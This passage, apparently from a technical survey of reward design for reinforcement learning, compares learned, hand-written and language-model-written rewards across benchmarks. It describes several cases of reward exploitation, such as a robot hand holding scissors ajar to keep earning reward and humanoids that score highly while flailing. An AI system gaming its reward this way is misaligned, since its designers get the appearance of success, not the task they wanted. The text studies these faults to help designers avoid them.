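Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against three other methods that have no reward model. In the longest episodes, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths they tried, though choosing the best length afterwards favours SP3O somewhat. In a separate test on making a language model's output less toxic, SP3O beat one alternative and matched another, and it learned faster than both when the outputs were longer. None of these tests included a method with a reward model, so they don't show that removing the reward model improves the policy.

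SP3O also needs far more answers. A reward model can score millions of steps after a few hundred comparisons, whereas SP3O needs new comparisons in every round. In the robot experiments, a program gave 50 answers for each pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, that works out to 900 pairs in each of 100 rounds, or 4.5 million answers. At 4 seconds each, people would need 5,000 hours, which would cost $100,000 at the wages in the lander plan. SP3O therefore suits tasks where a program or an AI model can judge cheaply. It has no reward model for the policy to exploit, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

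### Training from a fixed dataset

Sometimes nobody can collect comparisons during training, because the machine that produced the recordings may be too dangerous for a half-trained policy to control, or the labellers may no longer be available. The Pong agents show that it is risky to train freely on a reward fitted only to early behaviour. But a fixed dataset can be enough when the policy stays close to recordings that include good performance, as the PAWS results show.

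More comparisons help, but no particular number makes a fixed dataset safe. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, hard search on the drawer task became safe when they increased the simulated answers from 500 to 2,000. On the plate-sliding task, hard search with 2,000 answers still cut the true return from 977 to 319. On the window-opening task, search helped with every number of answers they tried, even though the robot spent most of its time in states outside the recordings.

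Policy training should be more cautious when there are few comparisons. With 500 comparisons, PAWS did best on three tasks with an effective sample size of 10% of the data, but with 50 it did best with a much larger share, which kept the policy closer to the average recording.

For the lander, a fixed dataset would be acceptable if it contained good landings on the pad as well as crashes, hovering and landings elsewhere, and if the training method penalised large departures from the recorded flights. Someone should still judge the finished policy's flights before anyone relies on it. If those flights reveal a fault, even one more round of comparisons can help. In the drawer experiment, the researchers who used half their answers to judge the planner's behaviour did so in a single extra round of 250 pairs.

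## Repairing, automating or combining the hand-written reward

Collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and watching for exploitation take a lot of work, and some faulty rewards can be fixed with less. A reward that trains bad policies may still contain useful information, and how much a designer can keep depends on what is wrong with it.

### When the score is right but late

When an episode's score is correct on average but comes only at the end, it doesn't show which steps earned it. *Return decomposition* divides the score among the steps, so an ordinary learning algorithm gets feedback during the episode. It needs no labeller because it uses the scores the agent already receives.

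The methods divide the score in different ways. Take three very short flights, each with a single score at the end:

| Flight | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake, drift, touch down | 90 |
| 2 | brake, brake, touch down | 180 |
| 3 | brake, drift, drift | 0 |

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict the final score from the steps so far, and gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. All three flights begin by braking, so the best prediction after the first step is their average score, 90. In flight 1, drifting lowers the prediction to 45, the average of flights 1 and 3, and touching down raises it to 90 again. The prediction starts at zero, so the three steps get 90, −45 and 45, which add up to the flight's score. In flight 2, the second braking step raises the prediction to 180, and the touchdown gets nothing because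 the network could already predict it.

The least-squares form instead fits one reward function, r̂, whose sums match the scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write its loss as

L = average over episodes of [score − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)]².

Any three rewards that add up to 90 would fit flight 1 alone. If each kind of step has a fixed reward, only one solution fits all three flights: 60 for braking, −30 for drifting and 60 for touching down. Real tasks seldom have only one solution. With 700 lander flights of 300 steps each, we have only 700 scores for 210,000 steps, so many reward functions fit, and some of them do little to help the policy learn.

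The least-squares loss is also slow to compute, because the network has to process every step of an episode to use one score. Ren and colleagues' randomised version picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. They prove that this adds a penalty to the loss for each episode:

T² · V · (1/K) · [1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)],

where V is the variance of the rewards within the episode. For flight 1, the rewards of 60, −30 and 60 have a variance of 1,800. The penalty is therefore 16,200 when K is 1, 4,050 when K is 2, and zero when K is 3. Three rewards of 30 would have no penalty at all, so a small K favours even rewards. This discourages the model from using extreme values that happen to fit, and Ren and colleagues found it crucial to performance in their experiments.

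When K is 1, each kind of step gets a third of the average score of the flights it appears in, counting a flight twice if the step occurs twice. The rewards for flight 1 under the three methods are:

| Method | Brake | Drift | Touch down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 90 | −45 | 45 | 90 |
| Least squares | 60 | −30 | 60 | 90 |
| Randomised, K = 1 | 37.5 | 10 | 45 | 92.5 |

In the last row, drifting still earns less than the other two steps, but its reward is positive. If episode length varies, that could encourage the craft to drift for longer.

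Another way to rule out accidental solutions is to give the reward model fewer inputs. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a short program that turns the raw readings into a few quantities that matter for the task. The least-squares fit uses only those quantities. For a humanoid robot that had to stand up, the programs reduced 376 readings to about six quantities, such as height and stability. The software runs each program on random states and returns any error messages to the language model until the program works. Without this check, at most 40% of the programs ran on any of the four tasks examined. The method beat earlier forms of return decomposition on four simulated robots, and on some tasks it also beat training on the original step-by-step rewards.

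None of these methods corrects a wrong score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a score leaves the best policies unchanged, so if the score favours the wrong policy, the redistributed rewards will too. The least-squares methods fit their rewards to the score as if it were correct. Random errors tend to average out over many episodes, but if landing beside the pad scores as high as landing on it, the fitted reward will also be as high. The experiments by Qu and colleagues could not have shown a wrong score being corrected, because each episode's score was the exact sum of the benchmark's own step rewards.

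Those scores also satisfied the assumption that a score is a sum over steps, which some scores do not. For example, if a flight's score depends on its hardest impact, two impacts of 5 should count as 5, but a sum would count them as 10.

### When the signals are known but not their weights

A designer may be able to measure everything that matters without knowing how to weigh the measurements. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, propose a method called HERON that only needs the signals ranked by importance. The software uses the ranking to compare pairs of episodes:

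1. It compares the totals of the most important signal. If they differ by more than a set margin, the better episode wins.
2. If they don't, it moves to the next signal, and so on down the ranking.
3. If no signal separates the two episodes, it discards the pair.

It then fits a reward model to the results with the Bradley–Terry loss. The margin for each signal is that signal's standard deviation across the recorded episodes.

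By the data-processing inequality, comparisons that a program computes from measurements add no information about the episodes. In HERON, the new information is the designer's ranking of the signals, which is usually easier to give than weights and doesn't depend on the signals' units.

However, the margins can create contradictions. Suppose the lander's designer ranks distance from the pad above fuel, with margins of 2 metres and 30 units:

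| Flight | Distance from pad | Fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 150 |
| B | 1.5 m | 110 |
| C | 3 m | 70 |

B beats A, because their distances are within the margin and B uses 40 units less fuel. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their distances differ by 3 metres, which exceeds the margin. No reward can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted model must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong. A margin of zero would remove such cycles, but then a centimetre of distance would outweigh any amount of fuel. In tests by Bukharin and colleagues, margins from zero to two standard deviations worked well.

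Their main test was a simulated network of four traffic lights. The six ranked signals included queue length, waiting time and the number of cars that got through. They compared HERON with a weighted sum of the signals that followed the same ranking, with each weight a fixed fraction of the one before, and tried ten fractions. HERON's policies did significantly better, as measured by a reward from earlier research. They also beat policies trained directly on that reward, so, as in the food-and-water grid, the reward that measured performance was not the best one to train on.

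Searching over all the weights without a ranking could also produce good policies, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning rounds. HERON took about 25% longer to train than a weighted sum, which is a small increase if it saves several rounds of tuning.

HERON's results were less impressive elsewhere. Given 50 attempts at each programming problem, models trained with HERON solved 10.2% of problems, and those trained with the best hand-written reward solved 9.8%. On four simulated robots whose signals had no obvious ranking, HERON did much better than the weighted sum on an ant-like robot and matched or slightly beat it on the other three. But on a running robot it scored 0.62, compared with 0.94 for training on the true reward. Bukharin and colleagues recommend the method for tasks with several signals that are easy to obtain and have a clear order of importance. HERON can't add a term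 for something that no signal measures.

### When a language model can write the reward

A language model can take over the writing and revising that designers usually do by hand. Eureka, an early system that inspired many others, works in four stages:

1. **Propose.** The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs.
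2. **Train.** The software trains a policy on each one.
3. **Evaluate.** It measures how well each policy performs the task and keeps the reward that produced the best policy.
4. **Revise.** The language model sees how each term of that reward changed during training and writes a new set of candidates.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%, so a designer who had asked for only one reward could have got the best or the worst.

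Later systems change parts of this loop. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward ranks recorded successes above failures. REvolve keeps several groups of candidates instead of only the best one. RDA uses a vision-language model to rate images of the trained policy instead of using a numerical measure of success.

The trials are necessary because a reward term can seem reasonable and still do harm. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot hand that had to open a pair of scissors. A language model added a reward for how far open they were, and the robot held them slightly open to keep collecting it. In a pot-lifting task, a reward for lifting speed was so erratic that learning collapsed.

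Yang and colleagues try to avoid the repeated trials. They train many policies in advance with different weights on common reward terms, estimate which terms cause success, and give the results to the language model. They report that the model can then write a reward for a new task in one attempt and match methods that revise repeatedly. This would help most when a designer has many tasks on similar robots, because training the policies in advance takes a lot of computation.

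### The BIRD benchmark

Papers on these systems use different tasks, language models and training budgets, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under matched conditions. It compares six methods (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA) on up to 21 tasks from four collections: Meta-World's robot arms, simple simulated robots, the Assistax care tasks, and walking and crawling from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, so it trained 40 policies, except for CARD, which trained four.

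A version of REvolve that ranked its candidates automatically instead of asking people scored highest on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA scored highest. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than you would expect given that it used about a tenth of the training.

The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

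- judging each policy at the point in training where its return under its own reward was highest, instead of at the end;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation.

Most of the others had small or uncertain effects, including several the researchers proposed themselves. With 30 tests at the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent benefit on average, so one of the four may not be real.

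Extra rounds of revision often added little. When the researchers split 16 Eureka candidates across different numbers of rounds, the number of rounds made no clear difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, though a single round of 16 did worst on three harder ones. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the *reference reward* that comes with each task. Across tasks, closeness to the reference reward had almost no correlation with how well the policies performed. The search was finding rewards that trained good policies, which is the goal of reward design.

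The researchers then built their own method from simple parts. They started with RDA, tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, and ended with a version called ERA-U. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the overall ranking, and both kept their places when every task used in development was left out. A designer trying this approach can therefore start with a simple loop. Most of the computing time goes to training policies. One search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor, based on the total for all the searches.

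### Good scores for strange behaviour

Five of the six methods used the benchmark's own measures of success during the search. A designer with a new task needs an equivalent measure, and any fault in it will affect which reward the search selects. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether each policy had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally.

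| Tasks | Correlation of completion ratings with benchmark scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World robot arms | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Simple simulated robots | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax care tasks | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The low figures have different explanations. In the care tasks, the raters were too generous because the camera often didn't show whether the tool had touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the reward was too easy to earn. It is based on moving forward in the right posture, but the raters didn't consider most of the resulting movement to be walking or crawling. They gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, always with high confidence. All nine policies that earned more than 75% of the reference reward looked unnatural.

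Both raters knew the purpose of the study, and across all tasks their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for completion (0.83). A larger panel might give different averages, but it seems unlikely to approve of a robot that flails its limbs. The backwards-hopping robot from the same study also shows that the reference reward itself was faulty. A better search using that reward could make the behaviour worse, just as longer training on a faulty reward can.

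Replacing the score with a vision-language model doesn't solve this. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings differed from the scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The model was therefore least accurate when choosing between good policies, which is when accuracy matters most to the search.

### Adding a learned term

If a hand-written reward covers most of the task, the designer can keep it and learn only what is missing. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds two rewards at every step, one from a short program and one from a neural network fitted to comparisons. Its software limits each to between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can dominate through its scale alone.

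A language model writes the reward program, but the software selects the candidate that agrees with the most comparisons, rather than training a policy on every candidate as Eureka does. This is faster and can also catch a policy that succeeds in the wrong way. In a hammering task, a reward that mainly tracks the nail can produce a robot that drives it in with the hammer's handle. A measure of task completion would count this as a success, but a judge who watches the video can reject it.

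A vision-language model compares short videos, and the network learns a reward from those comparisons. The model also estimates which frames matter most, and fitting shifts the reward towards those frames. This gives the network some guidance on how to divide a clip's total reward among its steps, which comparisons alone don't provide.

Ni and colleagues then tested the parts separately. The success rates below are averages over seven robot-arm tasks. The other columns are returns, where higher is better.

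| Reward | Robot-arm success | Fold cloth | Straighten rope | Carry water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, before revision | 53% | −0.68 | 15.8 | −88.1 |
| Program, after four revisions | 83% | −0.32 | 18.6 | −35.8 |
| Network, without frame weights | 42% | −0.15 | 17.4 | −53.3 |
| Network, with frame weights | 59% | −0.14 | 19.0 | −33.2 |
| Program and network together | 99% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |
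| Benchmark's hand-written reward | 99% | −0.08 | 18.1 | −18.3 |

The program did better with rigid objects, and the network did better with cloth, rope and water. The combination was at least as good as either part on every task. On the button-pressing task, the program alone succeeded in 59% of attempts and the network alone in 9%, but the combination always succeeded. The benchmark's detailed hand-written reward was still much better for carrying water, so a designer who already has a good formula may gain nothing from replacing it.

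These results come from three training runs per task, and no person made the comparisons. The vision-language model picked the video that was closer to completing the task in 51.5% of pairs, picked the wrong one in 15%, and gave no preference in the rest. The experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of reward can complement each other, but weaker evidence about whether the result matches what people want.

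Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used human answers. They collected 350 comparisons of routes for a simulated off-road robot, along with the reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The policy trained on

total reward = task reward + λ × learned reward,

after the software had put both rewards on a common scale. With λ = 0.2, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% on the task reward alone. This was a small test with four obstacle layouts. The task reward already penalised collisions and driving close to obstacles, so the gain may have come partly from extra guidance, not from a preference that the task reward lacked.

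### Choosing the mixing weight

The designer still has to choose λ, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. Suppose a robot has three options. Passing close to an obstacle earns 10 from the task reward and 2 from the learned reward. Taking a wider route earns 9 and 6. Waiting at the start, well away from every obstacle, earns 0 and 20. The learned reward for waiting is so high because labellers preferred clips with more clearance, and no clip showed a robot that stayed at the start.

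| λ | Pass close | Wider route | Wait at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 16 |

The robot takes the wider route only if λ is between 0.25 and about 0.64. At lower values the learned reward doesn't change the robot's choice, and at higher values the robot never leaves. Normalising the learned reward after each refit matters here too, because a refit that doubled it would halve both limits and make a λ of 0.4 too large.

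It is better to choose λ by labellers' judgements than by task score, because the task score leaves out whatever the comparisons were meant to add. Labellers can compare whole episodes from policies trained with a few values of λ, including zero as a baseline, without knowing which policy produced each episode.

A designer can also fit the two parts together. Suppose the comparisons imply that clip A should be 2 points ahead of clip B, and the hand-written reward already puts A 1.5 ahead. A network fitted separately would learn the full 2 points, and the sum would be 3.5. If the software includes the hand-written reward in the totals during fitting, the network only has to learn the missing 0.5. The software should fit a multiplier for the hand-written reward too, since that reward's units may not match the Bradley–Terry scale. The designer then doesn't have to choose λ separately, but the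 balance depends on the comparisons, so they need to include pairs on which the two rewards disagree.

### Which remedy for which fault

A reward can have several faults at once. Repairing the measurements first makes sense, because most other remedies rely on them.

| Fault | First remedy to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance makes correct scores vary | Average more episodes, or pool them in one model | Rare large rewards still need many episodes |
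| A sensor or log records the wrong result | Repair it, or check it against another record | Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error |
| The score is right but comes late | Return decomposition | A wrong score stays wrong |
| The signals are known and have a clear order of importance | HERON | It can't handle fine trade-offs well |
| The signals are known but have no clear order | Fit the weights to comparisons, or write a separate reward for each environment | The list of signals has to be complete |
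| Success is measurable but hard to learn from | Rewards written by a language model | The search can exploit faults in the measure |
| The reward lacks something that judges can see | Add a learned term | The balance between the terms needs checking |
| The reward lacks something that judges can't see | Measure it and add it to the formula | Comparisons of clips won't reveal it |
| People recognise good behaviour but can't write most of it down | Learn the whole reward from comparisons | It needs labellers during training and fresh checks afterwards |

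## Experiments that compare learned and hand-written rewards

Many papers report that a policy trained on a learned reward did better or worse than one trained on a hand-written reward. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know how much work went into each reward and who or what decided which policy was better.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both rewards should get the same tuning effort. The reward that comes with a benchmark may have been adjusted for years, and researchers usually choose the learning algorithm's settings in runs on that reward. But a designer's first draft is easy to beat. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of effort for both rewards if they include the time spent on labelling instructions and on the reward model's settings. Labelling 700 pairs for the lander takes a little under two hours, so the hand-written formula should also get at least two hours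 of improvement.

Both rewards should also get the same number of training steps and the same number of finished policies. Reporting the best of many runs raises a score even if the method is no better. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 5 runs is on average about 12 points above the mean, and the best of 30 is about 20 points above it.

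The policies trained on the two rewards should be compared using a measure other than either reward. For the lander, this could be the recorded impact speed and landing position, or the preferences of people who compare whole flights without knowing which reward produced them. These people should not be the ones who labelled the training pairs, because they would miss the same faults again. If a language model labelled the pairs, a different model should be used to judge the result.

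### Why most benchmarks favour the hand-written reward

Most experiments break this last rule because they measure success with the benchmark's own hand-written reward, R. No policy can have a higher average return J(π; R) than the policy that maximises it, so a learned reward can at best tie with R unless the learning algorithm fails to find the best policy for R. When a learned reward wins such a test, it has made learning easier. The test can't reveal that R favours the wrong behaviour, because success is defined as a high return under R.

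Comparing policies by their scores on the hand-written reward can be misleading, as the CARLA driving reward shows. It gives about 1,003 points for completing a one-kilometre trip, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Suppose a policy trained on this reward completes 45% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, while a policy trained on people's comparisons completes 40% and stays parked for the rest. The first averages 0.45 × 1,003 + 0.55 × 501 = 727 points and the second 401. The policy trained on the learned reward would score much lower, although almost anyone would rather ride in its car because it never crashes.

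A simulated labeller that answers comparisons using R passes R's faults on to the reward model, which then adds its own errors. Experiments with simulated labellers measure how well a method recovers a reward that someone already has. They are useful for comparing methods, but they are weak evidence about whether a designer should replace a reward that might be wrong with a learned one.

### The 2017 experiments

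Christiano and colleagues used benchmarks of this type, but removed several hints that could have made the tasks too easy. A simulated robot's episode normally ends when the robot falls over, which gives the learner information about the task even without a reward. They let the episodes continue and changed the reward to penalise falling, so the agent had to learn about falls from the comparisons. On Atari, they covered the score display so that the reward model couldn't read the score from the screen. The learning algorithms kept settings that had worked well for ordinary rewards, except for one that controlled exploration on the robot tasks. These settings probably favoured the hand-written reward, if they favoured either side.

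On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When a program used the true reward to make 1,400 comparisons, policies trained on the reward learned from them did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward.

The average results were similar, but training on a learned reward was less stable. That instability makes the results from human answers harder to interpret, because each comes from one training run, while the other curves average five. One of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks, and progress on a third was irregular because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred comparisons can be enough for tasks like these, but it can't show whether human answers did slightly better or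 worse than the true reward on any single task.

Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. When a program answered the comparisons, learned rewards matched or came close to training on the game's score on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, with only 3,300 comparisons. They approached that level more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, and never reached it on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Rewards learned from 5,500 human comparisons per game usually did about as well as those learned from the program's answers or slightly worse, and they failed on *Q\*bert*. On the racing game *Enduro*, they did better than training on the score.

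### The shaping explanation

Christiano and colleagues attribute the wins to reward shaping. In *Enduro*, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The labellers tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, so the reward model rewarded the approach as well as the pass.

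A reward model can provide some of this guidance even when the labeller counts only the score. Suppose a car spends 20 steps closing in on another and then passes it, for one point. The labeller prefers clips with a pass to clips without one, and most of the preferred clips also show some of the approach. The Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the total reward for each clip, so the model can give part of the credit to the approach. An agent that has never passed a car then earns some reward for getting closer to one. The same effect can cause harm if the model gives so much reward for the approach that the agent earns more by following a car forever than by passing it.

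The researchers offered this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately. The *Enduro* result also depends on the learning algorithm. DQN, a different algorithm, learned from the game's score and did about as well as the human-trained agent. The labellers had made up for one algorithm's weak exploration, and a designer might have solved the same problem by changing algorithms. The four-legged robot is stronger evidence for using labellers, because their preference for upright clips worked better than a hand-written bonus for staying upright.

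### Behaviour that had no reward

The backflip experiment had no existing reward to compare with the learned one. After less than an hour of labelling, the one-legged robot could perform a series of backflips and land upright each time. In a variant of *Enduro*, the researchers used about 1,300 comparisons to teach the car to drive level with the other cars. It did so for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

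These results show that comparisons can teach behaviour for which nobody has written a formula. The paper has no hand-written backflip reward to compare with the learned one, so we can't tell how well an engineer would have done with the same hour of work. The researchers also made the comparisons themselves and judged the finished behaviour from videos, which is probably good enough for something as recognisable as a backflip.

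### What later experiments changed

Later work confirmed that learned rewards can match the true reward on some tasks, but also found failures. Metz and colleagues tested ten environments with error-free feedback. In three of them, policies trained with at least one type of feedback matched experts trained on the true reward. Results were much worse for a swimming robot and a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot's policy was mediocre even though its reward model agreed closely with the true reward, while a humanoid came close to expert performance with a reward model that agreed poorly. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, Metz and colleagues collected all the feedback before training, which may explain some of the failures.

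On harder tasks, fitting a reward model from scratch can fail even with many comparisons. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, tested three standard preference-based methods, including PEBBLE, on nine simulated tasks, with a program answering up to 15,000 comparisons. They compared these with a method where a language model writes the reward as code and revises it using comparisons. In each of five rounds, the language model writes six rewards, the software trains a policy on each, and a judge picks the best and worst videos of the resulting behavior. The language model then receives the rewards behind those two videos and writes six more. The researchers count this as 49 comparisons in total.

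The table shows scores on five of the harder tasks, where higher is better. Eureka also revises reward code, but it has access to the true task score.

| Task | Best standard method, 15,000 comparisons | Reward code, no feedback | Reward code, 49 comparisons | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
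| Shadow robot hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.3 |

The methods differed in how many policies they trained. Each reported result is the best of five experiments. Each experiment with reward code trained 30 policies, so the reward-code result is the best of 150, while a standard method's result is the best of five. If all the policies were equally good on average, this difference would put the reward-code result ahead by about 1.5 standard deviations. Selection could explain part of the gap on the humanoid, but surely not the gap on the robot hands.

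Most of the gain came from the language model's rewards before any comparisons were added, as the third column shows. On the robot hands, these rewards already did far better than the standard methods. The model was given the task description and the simulator's code, while the standard methods had to learn everything from the answers. Adding comparisons improved the results on the four-legged robot and the Shadow hand but made little difference elsewhere.

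The comparison with Eureka is fairer, because both methods trained the same number of policies. Their scores differ by about one standard deviation or less on these tasks. Knowing only which policy was best and which was worst seems to have been about as useful as knowing the scores. The judge was again a program that picked by the true score, so it made no mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also tried the method with volunteers on five tasks. The volunteers' choices led to higher scores than no feedback on every task, although the differences on the humanoid and the Allegro hand were very small. The volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while the new policies trained.

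Their last task was to make a humanoid jump like a person, and they had no adequate score for it. The most common solution, in which the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, would have passed a simple measure such as height above the ground. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this jump in favor of a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

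Twenty other volunteers then compared this result with the best jump the language model had produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the guided one. The judges were more independent here than in most of the experiments above. The jump made without feedback was also picked from a larger set of policies, 180 in all. But the volunteers saw only one video per method, so their votes don't show how often the guided method would produce a better jump. Nobody wrote a jumping reward by hand for comparison.

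### EARS: comparing episodes that never happened

All of these methods have to produce behaviour before anyone can judge it, which is a problem when the behaviour is dangerous or a simulation is slow. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces EARS, a two-stage method that learns a reward without running any episodes.

In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They list possible objectives, keep those that can be measured from the available readings, and write each one as a short program. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the restrictions, and hospital capacity. The model also guesses the lowest and highest total each feature could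 reach over an episode.

In the second stage, the software makes up episodes by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. A labeller then compares two episodes. One might have little illness and a long lockdown, and the other more illness and looser rules. The two differ in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. The software then fits a weight to each feature, and the reward for a real step is the weighted sum of that step's features.

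Imagined episodes cost almost nothing, so the software can search a large number of pairs for an informative one. One version assumes that the answers contain no mistakes and keeps every set of weights that agrees with all of them. Suppose the penalty for a unit of illness is 1, and the answers so far allow a penalty between 0.1 and 0.5 for a unit of lockdown. Episode A has 10 units less illness than B and 30 more of lockdown. Its advantage is

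10 − 30 × 0.1 = 7 at one end of the range, and 10 − 30 × 0.5 = −5 at the other.

The pair is worth showing to the labeller because some of the remaining sets of weights predict A and others predict B. If the labeller picks A, the lockdown penalty must be below 0.33. If A had only 5 more units of lockdown than B, its advantage would be between 7.5 and 9.5, and every remaining set of weights would predict A. Another version allows for mistakes and, like the 2017 method, picks pairs for which several models make different predictions.

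### How EARS performed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting pandemic rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two hand-written rewards, which took turns as the true reward. They measured TAC, which here is how well a reward's ranking of 500 real episodes agrees with the true reward's ranking.

The alternative was to ask the same kind of language model to write the reward directly. In the most generous version, the model received a detailed description that another language model had written after seeing the true reward's code. EARS gave the same description to a language model that then compared imagined episodes. The table shows the average TAC over three repetitions.

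| Task | What the true reward covers | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Illness, restrictions, rule changes, and tightening when infections are low | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | The same without the last item | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Health risk and dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Cost of insulin and of low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway | Speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration | 0.17 | 0.20 |
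| Highway | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS helped most when the reward was hard to write. When the true reward was the average speed, the language model wrote it correctly, so comparisons could not improve it. Neither method worked for the first highway reward. With a vaguer description, like one a careful person might write, the TAC for the first insulin reward was 0.85 with EARS and 0.27 with direct writing. For the first highway reward, direct writing also reached 0.27, while EARS stayed near zero.

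The first pandemic reward shows why a detailed description may not be enough. Its formula subtracts up to 10 points whenever the government tightens the rules while infections are below 0.5% of the population. The strictest lockdown subtracts only 0.1 per step, or 19.2 over a 192-step episode. Two such decisions to tighten can therefore lower the reward more than a permanent lockdown does. The description gave the weight of this penalty but expressed the threshold only as a "negligible or very low" infection rate. Anyone who guessed a different threshold could have ranked many episodes wrongly.

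In a separate experiment, a program based on the true reward made the comparisons, with some random errors. After 2,000 answers, TAC was 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin rewards. The true reward applies only to real steps, so the researchers needed a substitute that could score imagined episodes. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 episodes that they used to compute TAC. Some information about the test therefore reached the learned reward, which made the test easier than it looks.

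This also affects the comparison with learning from real episodes. EARS needed far fewer answers than a network trained on comparisons of real episodes, and generally matched or beat a second network that saw only the sum of each reading over an episode. Both networks had the advantage of episodes from policies trained on the true reward, but the first took the readings from every step as one concatenated, unscaled input. With 96 readings and 5,760 steps in the insulin task, that would be about 550,000 inputs, far too many to learn from a few thousand comparisons. A standard reward model, which scores each step separately and adds up the results, would have been a stronger baseline.

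When the software generated hypothetical episodes from the raw readings instead of the features, TAC fell from 0.94 to about zero for the second pandemic reward and from 0.74 to 0.44 for the first insulin reward. The software wasted questions on the many raw readings that had nothing to do with the objective.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policies on the learned rewards, because training in these simulations required too much computation. TAC is an incomplete substitute for training. In the Lunar Lander user study, rewards with a moderately high TAC sometimes trained policies that never landed on the pad, and Metz and colleagues found the same weak link between agreement and performance. No person compared the imagined episodes, and some of them may describe combinations that could never occur. The results show that comparisons can recover a known trade-off better than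 a written description can. It is still unknown whether doctors or health officials could make such comparisons reliably.

### Single scores and comparisons in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice between scores and comparisons. A program can often check an answer in mathematics or code, but another language model usually judges a travel plan or a research report. That model can score each answer separately or compare answers in pairs.

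A common training method, GRPO, produces a group of answers to the same request and gives each an advantage of

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If they score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise in the judge's scores, changes the policy as much as a difference of 0.3. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in training image generators, whose judges often give similar images nearly identical scores.

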